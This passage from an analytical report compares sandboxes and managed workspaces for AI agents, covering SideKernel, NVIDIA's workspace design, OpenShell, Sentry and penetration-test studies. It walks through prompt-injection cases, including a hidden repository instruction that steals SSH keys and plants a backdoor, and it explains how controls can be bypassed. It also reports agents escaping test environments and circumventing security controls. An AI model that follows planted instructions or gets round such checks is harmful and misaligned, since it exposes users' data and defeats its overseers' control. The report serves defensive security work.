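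Typing `sidekernel` in a project folder starts a new microVM running Ubuntu. The VM mounts the current folder, so the agent edits the developer's actual files. Claude Code comes installed, and SideKernel copies in the user's skills and plugins. A credential proxy on the Mac adds the Claude login to outgoing requests, so the login stays outside the VM except briefly when a user first signs in from inside it. The agent can ask for a file from elsewhere on the Mac, but the user has to approve the transfer in a separate window. The `save` command keeps installed packages and settings for later sessions.

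Some of this convenience weakens security. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the mounted folder. SideKernel also makes every network port opened in the VM available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer a harmful service there. Users can switch off all outside traffic except to Anthropic's servers, but they cannot set their own list of allowed addresses.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes in 23 tests of features such as pasting images and keeping packages after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. He designed the tests, wrote one of the products and judged the results, which he acknowledges as a source of bias. The tests do not measure start-up time, memory or processor use, so a company cannot use them to estimate the resources needed to run SideKernel on hundreds of laptops. SideKernel's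 VM runs Linux, so it is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications, and nobody has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

Before building it, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents.

| Use of a sandbox | Coding-agent users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Currently use one | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one and stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Have never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and nine thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Of the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. For these users, inconvenience seems to have been a bigger obstacle than slow performance.

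Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He concludes that real adoption is probably well below the survey's 38.2%. That is likely for sandboxes people install on purpose, but the survey may also have missed some built-in ones. Seven of the 35 respondents who said they had never used a sandbox also said the one in their coding agent was sufficient. Counting them as current users would raise current use to 33 of 68, or about 49%. Others may have used Codex's sandbox without noticing, since it is on by default. The survey suggests that many technical people do not set up isolation for themselves, but its adoption rate is unreliable.

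### A malicious repository under three set-ups

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in an unfamiliar open-source project. A hidden comment in the project's instructions tells the agent to run `prepare.sh` before testing, and the agent does so. The script tries to steal the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other servers, and to leave something behind on the machine. It also changes the project's source code.

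The first set-up has no sandbox, and the developer has approved the script out of habit. In the second, Claude Code's kernel-rule sandbox is on with its default file and network settings. In the third, Claude Code runs inside SideKernel with its own sandbox off.

| What the script tries | No sandbox | Kernel rules | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the SSH keys | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails, because the keys are not in the VM |
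| Send data to the attacker | Sends the keys | Waits for the user to approve the address | Can send project files unless the network switch is on |
| Add a line to `~/.zshrc` | Succeeds | Fails | Changes only a file in the VM |
| Add a hook to the project's agent settings | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds, because the folder is shared |
| Hide a backdoor in the source code | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

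Without a sandbox, the script has the developer's full permissions. It can copy the keys within seconds, and the line in `~/.zshrc` runs whenever the developer opens a terminal, even after they delete the project.

Under kernel rules, the script can read the keys but cannot send them out on its own. The developer sees a request to connect to an unknown address, which is a good reason to stop and inspect the script. Carelessly approving the request would release the keys, and approving a retry outside the sandbox might too, because the script would have full access there. If an existing rule allows the command, the retry would run without a prompt, which gives administrators a strong reason to disable such retries.

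The microVM protects the keys better because it contains none for the script to read. A password stored in the project folder would still be exposed. The change to the start-up file disappears with the VM unless someone saves the environment, in which case later sessions would start with the attacker's change. Prasakis mentions no approval step for `save`, so a hijacked agent might be able to run it itself.

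The hook stays in the project folder on the Mac, and could run with the developer's full rights if they later open the project in Claude Code outside the VM. Claude Code's sandbox is the weaker boundary, but it gives better protection on this step because it protects those settings, while SideKernel shares the whole folder. Turning on Claude Code's sandbox inside the VM would protect the settings there too, provided it works there.

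All three set-ups allow the backdoor, because editing source code is the agent's job. NVIDIA leaves it to the user to catch manipulated output, so the developer has to read the changes before running them. If the developer runs the repaired program from an ordinary terminal without reading the changes, the attacker's code runs outside any sandbox.

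## The case for running agents in managed workspaces

A sandbox on a laptop stops working when the employee closes the lid, and the employee can often change its settings. A company can avoid both problems by moving the agent, its tools and its working files to a computer that the company runs in a data centre or rents in the cloud. The employee still gives instructions and reads the results on the laptop. The company creates the remote machine, records what happens on it and can delete it.

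NVIDIA's *Secure Agent Workspace Reference Design*, last updated on 1 June 2026, is a detailed blueprint for customers to build this arrangement. NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* calls the employee's browser, terminal or code editor "a presentation layer, not an execution layer". NVIDIA sells hardware for such workspaces, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

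### Everyday work on a replaceable machine

Microsoft's February guardrails also put the agent on a separate machine, but they limit it to non-sensitive data. NVIDIA intends its workspace for daily work, and *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* lists connections to code repositories, tickets, documents, chat and mailboxes. An agent with these connections can do far more than one with an empty test mailbox, but it can also steal or damage far more if hijacked, so the company using it needs stronger controls around it.

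The workspace keeps running while the employee is offline, but NVIDIA wants it to be replaceable. NVIDIA's *Operating Properties* advises users to save their work to the company's main systems often, so they lose little if the workspace is rebuilt. NVIDIA also recommends refreshing the system image periodically, which removes anything an attacker has hidden in the operating system. An instruction planted in the agent's memory may survive a refresh, because a company can keep users' working files on separate network storage.

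NVIDIA lists three risks. An agent may make an accidental change, such as updating the wrong ticket. A hidden instruction may redirect the agent. An attacker may exploit a flaw to take over the workspace's operating system. The VM keeps such an attacker from directly reaching the employee's own computer. It does less against the first two, because an agent can cause that harm through accounts it is supposed to use. NVIDIA addresses those two risks with further controls in two phases.

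### Phase one puts controls around the VM

NVIDIA assumes that the company already looks after its VMs, with regular updates and endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on a machine and raises alerts. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* then adds five controls:

1. A VM for each user. The company creates it from an approved image. According to NVIDIA's *What Secure Agent Workspace Is Not*, ordinary containers are insufficient, because an agent that escaped from one could reach its neighbours on the same kernel.
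2. Single sign-on. Employees enter the workspace with their normal company login, through an access broker that opens short sessions and records them.
3. Default-deny egress. The workspace can connect only to destinations that the security team has listed.
4. Human approval for changes. An agent may read, search, summarise and draft alone. A person must approve anything it wants to change, delete, send or publish.
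5. Central logs. Records of workspace activity go to one place where the security team can watch for suspicious behaviour.

The fourth control addresses accidents like Summer Yue's, since her agent would have needed approval before deleting any email. In phase one, though, an agent that holds a mail token and can connect to the mail server might bypass approval by deleting messages without the approved connector. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* requires that an agent never see raw credentials, but the credential proxy that makes this possible arrives in phase two.

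The malicious repository from the laptop example would also do less damage in a phase-one workspace. The script that steals SSH keys would not find those on the developer's laptop, though it could take any that someone had copied into the workspace. It could send data only to listed destinations, but listing all of GitHub would leave the same gap as in Claude Code's sandbox. A line added to a start-up file would run only inside the workspace. The script could hide a backdoor in the agent's copy of the code, but a person would have to approve the merge before the backdoor reached the company's main repository.

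### Phase two adds checks inside the VM

In phase two, the agent runs in a sandbox within the VM, and a credential proxy adds passwords and tokens to approved requests. A central team writes the sandbox's rules. NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation*, the design's on-premises version, recommends keeping those rules in a Git repository where colleagues can review them. The company digitally signs each approved set, and a small program in the VM checks the signature before applying the rules. An agent that edits its copy therefore cannot produce a valid replacement.

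NVIDIA also wants the company to check that the rules are active before every action the agent takes. Each tool call uses a short-lived credential that the company can trace to the agent, the workspace and the employee responsible. A signed delegation record lists the task, permitted resources and tools, duration and approval requirements for one engagement.

Such a record is narrower than an ordinary account permission. For OpenAI's invoice-paying agent, it could include the payment tool but no tool for accepting contracts. The agent then couldn't renew a subscription through a contract form, but it could still renew one if that required only a payment.

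NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* sets out which controls should remain after an attack:

| What the attacker controls | Remaining controls in phase one | What phase two adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decisions, through prompt injection | Listed destinations, human approval, logs | Sandbox rules, credential proxy, a policy check on each call |
| The agent's process, through a software flaw | Process limits, listed destinations | Tighter limits on processes and system calls, secrets held by the proxy |
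| The VM's operating system | Outside monitoring, a kill switch, login revocation, a rebuild | Signed policies, and secrets outside the VM if the company hosts the proxy there |
| The hypervisor, which runs all the VMs | None within the design | None within the design |

An attacker with full control of the operating system could probably read secrets from a proxy running in the same VM, so NVIDIA's claim that the added layer in phase two "survives an in-VM-OS compromise" is too broad. NVIDIA specifies a proxy outside the VM for regulated customers, so a company that wants this protection should check where its own proxy runs.

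According to NVIDIA, companies can deploy phase one today with VM and login systems that many already have. It is also the more important phase for a company whose agents now run on laptops, because it provides a separate machine, a limited network and a required approval. A company should still add the credential proxy before connecting an agent to important accounts.

### OpenShell and the path of one request

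NVIDIA's own software for phase two is OpenShell, an open-source runtime that can run agents such as Claude Code and Codex. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four parts:

- The sandbox runs the agent and uses the kernel to restrict its files and network access. The restrictions also apply to code the agent writes and any programs it starts.
- The supervisor decides whether each outbound request may proceed. Every sandbox has one.
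- The gateway creates and deletes sandboxes, distributes their policies and keeps teams separate. It has no connection with OpenClaw's Gateway.
- The policy prover uses formal logic to compare a policy with limits set by the operator. If the policy would allow something outside those limits, the prover gives an example of the forbidden action.

The prover checks a model of the permissions, so its result depends on how completely that model covers the connected services. It also cannot determine whether a permitted action is sensible.

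NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains how the supervisor handles network traffic. If an agent tries to update a ticket in an online ticketing service, for example, the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program tries to connect. It has no direct route to the internet, so the sandbox passes the request to the supervisor.
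2. The supervisor looks for a rule that matches the destination, the port and the program making the request. It also compares the program's digital fingerprint with the one it first recorded, which stops an agent from replacing an approved program with another.
3. If no rule matches, the supervisor blocks the connection and shows it to an operator. An approved destination stays available until someone deletes the sandbox.
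4. If a rule matches, the supervisor looks up the destination's network address. It rejects internal addresses that the policy has not declared, and always blocks some sensitive ones, including the cloud metadata address from which programs can often obtain credentials.
5. The supervisor decrypts the request and checks it against any detailed rules for the service. These rules can allow the agent to read tickets but not delete them.
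6. The agent's request contains a placeholder instead of a password or token. The supervisor replaces it with the real credential if the destination is one where the agent may use it, and sends the request.

Two default settings weaken step 5. If the operator lists a destination without choosing a protocol to inspect, the supervisor allows any kind of web request to it. Even with detailed rules, the supervisor by default logs violations but lets the requests through. An agent with read-only rules could therefore delete tickets until the operator changed the setting from `audit` to `enforce`. NVIDIA recommends starting with `audit` to find rules that would interrupt legitimate work. That is sensible in a trial, but a company should switch to `enforce` before relying on the rules in production.

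The approval in step 3 also differs from the Secure Agent Workspace design, where only the platform team can add destinations and neither the employee nor the agent can request one during a task. A company that uses OpenShell in such a workspace should not let employees act as the operator who approves new connections.

OpenShell does not have to run in a managed workspace. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* recommends a local installation for individual developers and a server cluster for shared teams. It also places the supervisor, the program that enforces the rules, inside the sandbox workload. Newer documentation places it outside, which is safer because an attacker who takes over the workload doesn't automatically reach the supervisor.

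### Sentry watches from separate hardware

OpenShell normally runs on the same computer as the agent, so an attacker who took over the whole computer might disable OpenShell. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Sentry, a monitor that runs on separate hardware. The announcement followed reports from several AI companies that their agents had escaped from test environments.

Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit that handles network traffic with its own processors. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD systems, the unit sits on the only path between the agent's computer and the AI model. An agent needs the model to choose its next action, so Sentry is well placed to observe the agent and cut off its access to the model. Losing that access would not by itself stop a script already running. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that Sentry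 can also quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

Companies can download OpenShell now, but Sentry is part of a reference system design and requires supported hardware. Scale AI, which builds AI systems for companies and governments, endorsed the wider design in a statement reported by Help Net Security. It said it was using the design but didn't describe how Sentry had performed. Ordinary laptops don't have a BlueField-4 unit, so Sentry strengthens the case for managed workspaces only for companies that buy or rent the necessary servers.

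### OpenClaw Enterprise

OpenClaw's developers are working on their own platform for companies. Lin announced it in *OpenClaw Enterprise* (2026) on 29 September as an open-source system for managing many long-running agents in sensitive environments. Lin says most organisations' IT departments ban software like OpenClaw by default because they want stronger common standards for security and governance. He cites feedback from organisations but no survey.

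Unlike the original OpenClaw, OpenClaw Enterprise aims to support groups that need firm boundaries between them. It adds detailed permissions, records of what agents do and reviews by language models, and lets companies replace the model, the sandbox or the agent software. The reviews have the same weakness as Codex's model-based approvals.

OpenAI began the project and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, which has developed it further with Red Hat and NVIDIA. Red Hat and OpenAI are running internal pilots. Lin quotes an OpenAI employee who praises an agent called Androidclaw for finding faults in the company's software, writing fixes and merging them. The employee does not say in the quotation whether a person approves each merge, which NVIDIA's phase one would require. The praise also comes from the company that started the project, so it is weak evidence of how well the controls work.

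At the announcement, Lin considered the software suitable for internal pilots. He promised a reference architecture "in the coming weeks" to show how the protections fit together, and version 1.0 later in the year. Companies can host the software themselves for free, but a pilot release is a weak basis for giving agents access to important production systems.

### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

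Many companies already use Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) proposes a way to secure agents that run on it and manage a company's online services, for example by reading error logs and restarting programs. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls the agent's decisions, and examines which safeguards outside the model would still limit the damage.

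The architecture's seven layers cover identity, permissions, isolation, network access, tools, secrets and detection. A further layer handles human approval and spending limits. Agents can read data and propose changes automatically, but in production a person must approve direct changes, and agents may not delete anything.

Podala Narasimha illustrates the layers with an attacker who writes an instruction into a log for any agent that reads it to shut down an online shop's checkout. One agent, which can only read data, summarises the log for a second agent that plans the response. If the second agent still follows the attacker's instruction, a gateway blocks the request to reduce the number of running copies of the checkout to zero. If the gateway is misconfigured, Kubernetes should block the same change.

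The sample code for that last check covers only requests from accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster, but in the architecture, separate tool servers make the changes under accounts in another section. According to the paper's text, the rule should cover both sets of accounts. A company that copied the sample without adding the tool servers' accounts would lose the third defence against this attack. Podala Narasimha calls the samples illustrative, and the mistake is easy to correct, but it shows why a company needs to test each layer separately.

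The cloud provider also affects how much work the company has to do. Podala Narasimha compares the managed Kubernetes services of the three largest providers:

| | Amazon EKS | Azure AKS | Google GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for agent code | The customer installs and updates it | Managed, with lightweight VMs | Managed, with gVisor |
| Outbound rules based on host names | Requires extra software | Paid add-on | Available with Google's newer network system |

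Google offers the most complete managed sandbox in this comparison, but it relies on gVisor, which handles a program's system calls in place of the host's kernel and is not a VM. NVIDIA requires VM-level isolation or a dedicated machine for agents that run arbitrary code, so Google's option may not meet NVIDIA's standard, although Podala Narasimha accepts it.

### Hosted workspaces from other vendors

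*Secure Agent Environment*, from Teleport, which sells access-control software, recommends a VM with an expiry time, so that untrusted code exists only as long as a task needs it. The employee, the VM and the agent each have an identity that other systems can check, and Teleport logs the agent's operations. Teleport offers a service called Beams that runs the VMs on infrastructure Teleport manages.

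Beams and NVIDIA's workspace differ mainly in how long the machine lasts. A short-lived VM suits a single coding task, and it gives an attacker less time and fewer saved files to poison. An assistant that remembers an employee's projects for months needs persistent storage, which the company would have to review even if it replaced the VM every day. Teleport claims that isolating an agent from the system is "the only truly secure way" to prevent abuse. This is a vendor's opinion, and it leaves out the harm an agent can do through access the company deliberately granted.

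A company that already manages its staff's Windows machines may find Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents easier to adopt than a new platform.

### Cost and convenience

As with Microsoft's guardrails, the largest obvious cost is a separate VM for each user, although several VMs can share one server. NVIDIA's *Deployment Tiers* describes setups ranging from a single Linux VM for a small trial to a managed fleet for a broad rollout. The fleet requires a dedicated platform team, central records, budget controls and a process for handling incidents. NVIDIA gives no prices. A company that connects to a hosted model may not need graphics processors in the workspaces, which would reduce the cost considerably.

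The controls also make agents less convenient. Employees have to log in again regularly, and an agent cannot browse the public web freely because the network list blocks unknown sites. NVIDIA recommends a separate sandbox with public data for that kind of work. An agent may write fifty replies overnight, but they will all wait until someone approves them in the morning. Podala Narasimha warns of approval fatigue, which coding agents already cause on laptops, and moving the agent to a data centre does not reduce the number of approvals.

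### Dependence on a vendor

NVIDIA tries to address concerns about dependence on it by allowing "OpenShell or equivalent" and several kinds of VM. It also supports ODIS, an open standard for agent identity and delegation that is still under development. Because OpenShell is open source, a company could keep using and modifying it if NVIDIA stopped maintaining it. Moving to another runtime would still mean rewriting policies, retraining staff and retesting every connection. Sentry creates a stronger dependence because it needs NVIDIA's hardware.

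Some of the software is also new. NVIDIA lists OpenShell's latest version as 0.1.7 and says that NemoClaw, the agent package it suggests for the workspace, has been in "early preview" since 16 March 2026. A company that adopts them now should expect changes that require new tests.

Tigera's *NVIDIA OpenShell Secures the Agent. Who Governs the Fleet?* argues that companies need another product alongside OpenShell to govern many agents together. Tigera sells such a product. OpenShell's gateway already manages policies for many sandboxes, so a company should check whether the gateway lacks anything important before buying another product.

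Podala Narasimha offers a more practical way to limit dependence. A company can keep one repository of rules about what agents may do and use them with every cloud provider, changing only the parts that control isolation and network access. This works best if the company plans for it before writing hundreds of provider-specific rules.

### Concentration of access

A managed workspace puts many agents and connections behind a few shared components. In NVIDIA's design, employees reach their workspaces and agents reach internal company services through the same access broker. NVIDIA warns that if anyone finds a way around the broker, "bypass = bypass-everything". The agents' connections also pass through a single pair of servers at the edge of the corporate network. An attacker who takes over the broker or the hypervisor could reach many workspaces, whereas taking over one laptop normally gives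 an attacker only one employee's access.

Centralisation also helps defenders. NVIDIA requires the broker to end a session within seconds of the company revoking an employee's access, and the security team can stop a VM without finding the employee or the laptop. Centralisation is probably a good trade-off for a company with a capable platform team, but a small company that cannot maintain the broker properly might be safer with a few separate machines and very limited accounts.

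### The lack of independent tests

No independent test yet shows how much safer these workspaces make agents in practice. In its table of remaining controls, NVIDIA analyzes its own design and presents no measured attack results. Lin and Teleport likewise describe protections in their own products. Podala Narasimha has no product to sell, but the paper compares controls with imagined attacks and reports no success rates, delays or costs.

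Podala Narasimha suggests adapting AgentDojo, a set of prompt-injection tests for agents that use tools, to Kubernetes. A useful comparison would test the same agent with the same tasks and attacks on a laptop, in a local sandbox and in a managed workspace, and measure both the damage and the work completed. Until someone publishes such results, a company can run a smaller version during its pilot, using invented data and deliberately misconfiguring one control at a time.

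## Whether the isolation boundary holds

OpenAI and Anthropic let their coding agents work every day on the developer's own computer, restricted by kernel rules, and Malwarebytes considers a container good enough for OpenClaw. In February, Microsoft advised using only a VM or a separate device. NVIDIA gives each user of its managed workspace a VM and adds a sandbox inside it.

The two sides disagree about how far to trust a kernel that the agent shares with other programs. Supporters of VMs want a second barrier in case the kernel has a flaw, while supporters of lighter methods can cite regular kernel updates and easier use. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern only one of the ways an isolated agent can do harm.

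### Three causes of failure

- **A flaw in the boundary.** A programming error in the kernel, the sandbox software or the virtual machine monitor lets the agent do something the rules forbid. Updates fix known flaws, and a separate kernel limits the damage from some of them.
- **An opening in the configuration.** The boundary works as designed, but someone has shared the whole home folder, allowed connections to any address or given a container administrator rights over its host.
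- **An action that never passes through the boundary.** The agent sends a confidential file through the chat account it is supposed to use, or shows one user's notes to another user of the same agent. The sandbox has nothing to block.

A separate kernel helps mainly with the first cause. It does not stop an agent from deleting a shared folder or sending a harmful message. A security team that is told an agent "escaped its sandbox" should therefore identify which cause applies before paying for a stronger sandbox.

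### The flaw in OpenClaw's container sandbox

OpenClaw can run its tools in a Docker container. An error in how it prepared commands for the container meant that a logged-in user who could set environment variables could influence what ran there. GitHub published an entry for this flaw, CVE-2026-24763, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 2 February 2026 (CVE Program, *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable*, 2026).

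OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which also fixed the Control UI flaw. They added tests to catch the error if it returns, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot Docker Execution has Authenticated Command Injection via PATH Environment Variable* (2026).

The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, but both texts describe the unintended commands as running inside the container, and neither describes an escape to the host. On 4 February, the American agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. The GitHub Advisory Database warns that the risk is greater if the container is privileged or misconfigured.

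The case is weak evidence against containers in general. It does show that a sandbox depends on more than the kernel, because the error was in OpenClaw's own code. A product that uses VMs also needs code to pass commands into them, and that code can have errors too.

### Openings in two commercial agent products

Server products provide better evidence on configuration. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research ran two tests in which they attacked proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made commercial agents safer than open-source ones. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (May 2026) reports the results without naming the products.

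The first product helps developers fix bugs. When the owner of a code repository tags a bug report, one group of agents looks for the faulty code and another can write a repair. The testers had the source code and attacked a copy outside the live service. They found that a person who could only submit bug reports could manipulate the suggested repair and run commands on the machine hosting the agent. The container on that machine could connect freely to outside servers and reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

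The second product lets users build their own agents, with a Python interpreter and custom tools. Users were meant to run code on it, so the testers focused on what that code could reach. They again found a weakly isolated container with no limits on outbound connections. The container held leftover certificates and details of internal systems. Its storage also kept files between sessions, so one user might have seen another's data.

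Most of these weaknesses came from access that the container's setup left open. Eykholt and colleagues report no flaw in the kernel or the container software, and a VM with the same open network and leftover files would have had many of the same problems.

The developers of the bug-fixing product had relied on three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it was inadequate |
|---|---|
| The owner's tag counted as consent to everything the agent did | The owner could not see all the instructions the agent would read |
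| Lists of permitted and forbidden commands | Some permitted commands could do more than the developers expected |
| Cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications | Its monitoring looked for outside attackers, while the agent acted from a trusted internal service |

OpenClaw has had a similar problem with its command lists. *OpenClaw's POSIX node system.run safe-bin allowlist could be widened by shell expansion* (GitLab Advisory Database, 2026) describes how OpenClaw could approve a command that then did something different from what OpenClaw had checked. The flaw affected only certain paired devices with automatic approval.

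Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. It should run under an account with few rights and kernel-enforced limits, in an environment cleared of secrets, and connect only to authorised addresses. They also want companies to decide access by task and data instead of by a fixed role, check the agent's inputs and outputs, and log its steps. Few developers are experts in all these measures, so Eykholt and colleagues ask researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call.

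Their sandboxing advice relies on containers and kernel rules and does not require VMs. This is closer to OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions than to Microsoft's, although they wrote about servers that a professional team maintains.

Two products are too few to show how common such openings are, and neither ran on an office computer. But the team also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026 and found similar risks. OpenClaw ran its main session outside the sandbox by default, so a hijacked agent could in theory change its own program and turn off protections. Its permission lists applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority, so even a careful administrator could leave an opening by mistake.

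### Actions inside the boundary

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agent runtimes with operating systems to explain why an intact sandbox may not prevent harm. In this comparison, the language model is an untrusted user and the runtime is the kernel, which should control what that user can do. Tools correspond to system calls and skills to programs.

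The comparison with operating systems fails on memory isolation, where operating systems are strongest. An operating system stops one program from reading another's memory. The runtimes in the study put the results of different tools into one shared context and did not reliably separate one user's conversations from another's. A sandbox around the whole runtime does not stop the agent from revealing one user's secret to another, because the secret never crosses the sandbox's boundary.

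The researchers tested four runtimes in spring 2026. One was OpenClaw with its default settings. IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw, runs individual tools in small sandboxes. Nanobot's code is kept short so that people can review it, and the researchers turned on its optional sandbox. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs a complete OpenClaw installation inside a restricted container.

The tests covered 16 attacks, using either a malicious skill or messages from a person allowed to talk to the agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table counts successes and leaves out attacks that did not apply to a particular runtime.

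| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and new code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
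| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandboxes in IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw worked fairly well, with only two of the 15 attacks on them succeeding. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other obtained NemoClaw's system prompt, the model's base instructions. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes. But in the same three runtimes, 11 of 13 attacks on the separation of users, skills and memory succeeded.

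NemoClaw is the clearest example. Its container protected stored credentials, program files and settings, and its network rules stopped the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses. But the agent still revealed one user's data to another and sent an unrequested message to an outsider through Telegram, which it needed for its normal work. All four runtimes failed the tests for both behaviors.

IronClaw has a different gap because it sandboxes tools that the runtime calls directly, but not those the runtime reaches through a Model Context Protocol server. NemoClaw avoids most of that problem by enclosing the entire agent, but this did not help it separate users.

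The leak between users matters mainly for shared agents, since a private agent has only one user. OpenClaw's developers do not promise to isolate users on one Gateway from each other. The unwanted message is a risk for both shared and private agents.

OpenClaw's total of 16 looks worse than it is. The default installation had no sandbox, so its five failures in that row don't measure the quality of OpenClaw's optional container. The choice of model also made a large difference. The main tests used Qwen3.5, a freely downloadable model. When the researchers repeated them on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded. They did not adapt OpenClaw's attack messages to the new model, so a persistent attacker might do better. Their conclusion that the model makes little difference to many of the attacks fits IronClaw better than OpenClaw, since IronClaw still failed six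 of 12 tests with GPT-5.5.

Pirch and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all four runtimes, and newer versions may behave differently. For a lasting solution, they suggest giving each tool only the data it needs, making each skill declare its permissions, and applying the same outbound rules to web requests, email and chat. They note that each runtime has some useful protections, so combining them would help even before new ones are built.

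Neither this study nor IBM's compares the strength of a container with that of a VM. Pirch and colleagues ran every runtime inside a VM, but only to restore a clean copy after each test. Their results support spending more effort on permissions and separation, whichever kind of sandbox a company chooses.

### The laboratory incidents and NVIDIA's claim

The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* reports that in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments that the companies had intended to be isolated, and that some of OpenAI's agents reached other organisations' systems. Isolation can therefore fail without an outside attacker, even at companies with a great deal of expertise. Office agents also run into blocked actions, bugs and missing tools, and NVIDIA says agents can stray from a task when this happens, according to Help Net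 Security.

The incidents do not show how often an agent on an office computer would break out, because the laboratories were testing powerful models under conditions unlike those on a laptop where an agent sorts mail. The incidents also do not settle the argument about kernels, since any of the three causes can let an agent act outside its intended limits.

NVIDIA used the best-known incident, the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, to promote OpenShell and Sentry. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* quotes Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, as saying that "from what we know" the platform "could have stopped the breach" if laboratories had used it early on to evaluate models. Both news reports also include a stronger claim than Boitano's, that the platform "would have prevented" the attack.

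The claim is plausible. OpenShell's rules would block a connection to Hugging Face if an evaluation did not need one, and NVIDIA argues that the model's output cannot influence how OpenShell enforces those rules. Sentry would be a second safeguard if OpenShell failed.

But any well-configured egress control could provide the first protection, and the laboratories already believed that their environments were secure. NVIDIA would have to show that its boundary would have held where theirs failed. It announced the platform more than two months after the breach and has not published a reconstruction of the attack with the platform in place. It also has a commercial interest because it sells the hardware and had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

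In October, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that agents had circumvented security controls while using tools, credentials and services. This makes the claim harder to assess, because a platform can stop misuse of a permitted service only if its rules or monitoring detect it. NVIDIA's promise to quarantine an agent within milliseconds does not show how reliably Sentry would detect an agent that was misusing a service. The closest independent evidence comes from tests of NemoClaw, which had mixed results and took place before NVIDIA introduced Sentry.

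For now, the claim is a reasonable hypothesis about laboratories. It says less about office laptops, which lack the hardware for Sentry.

### A test that could settle the disagreement

An independent laboratory could build on Pirch and colleagues' method. They restored each machine to the same saved state before every attack, then used a monitor in the operating system's kernel to record what the agent and its child processes did. These records are more reliable than the agent's replies, because an agent may report success or failure incorrectly. The researchers promise to release their test software once the paper is accepted.

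The new test should run the same agent, model and office tasks under kernel rules and in a container, a microVM, a full VM and a separate device. It would need three parts, one for each cause:

1. Specialists attack each boundary with equal time and money, using fully updated software and no deliberate openings. This part would show how much protection a separate kernel adds.
2. Ordinary administrators set up each product from its documentation. Testers then count the openings they leave.
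3. Testers try to misuse the files, accounts and message channels that the agent needs for its work.

Three attempts per attack are too few for the third part. An attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row. If 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time under those conditions. Repetition is less useful in the first part, since a thousand failed attempts with old methods reveal little about an undiscovered flaw. Testers should therefore publish how much effort the specialists put in, and repeat the exercise after major updates.

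They should also record how many office tasks the agent completed, because otherwise a sandbox that blocks everything would score best. The test could include NVIDIA's platform. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) reports that the platform's full design is now available and also supports Windows and some local NVIDIA machines.

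Laboratory results would not show which cause is most common in real companies. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a Linux Foundation proposal to collect reports of agent incidents and near misses confidentially and identify controls that fail repeatedly. Outside researchers should be allowed to check the analysis, because NVIDIA is helping to draft the scheme.

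If the specialists escaped from containers much more often than from VMs, Microsoft's stricter rule would be worth its cost even for coding agents. If both boundaries held and most of the damage came through openings and permitted channels, a company could keep the lighter sandbox and spend the money on configuration and narrower permissions. Until someone runs such a test, a VM is the safer choice for an unattended agent that installs outside code, as long as the company doesn't share sensitive folders with the VM.

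## Whether isolation protects the accounts an agent can use

A VM limits what an agent can reach on the host computer, but a mail server normally accepts a valid token from any computer. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to delete messages it has permission to delete, the server receives an authenticated request and carries it out.

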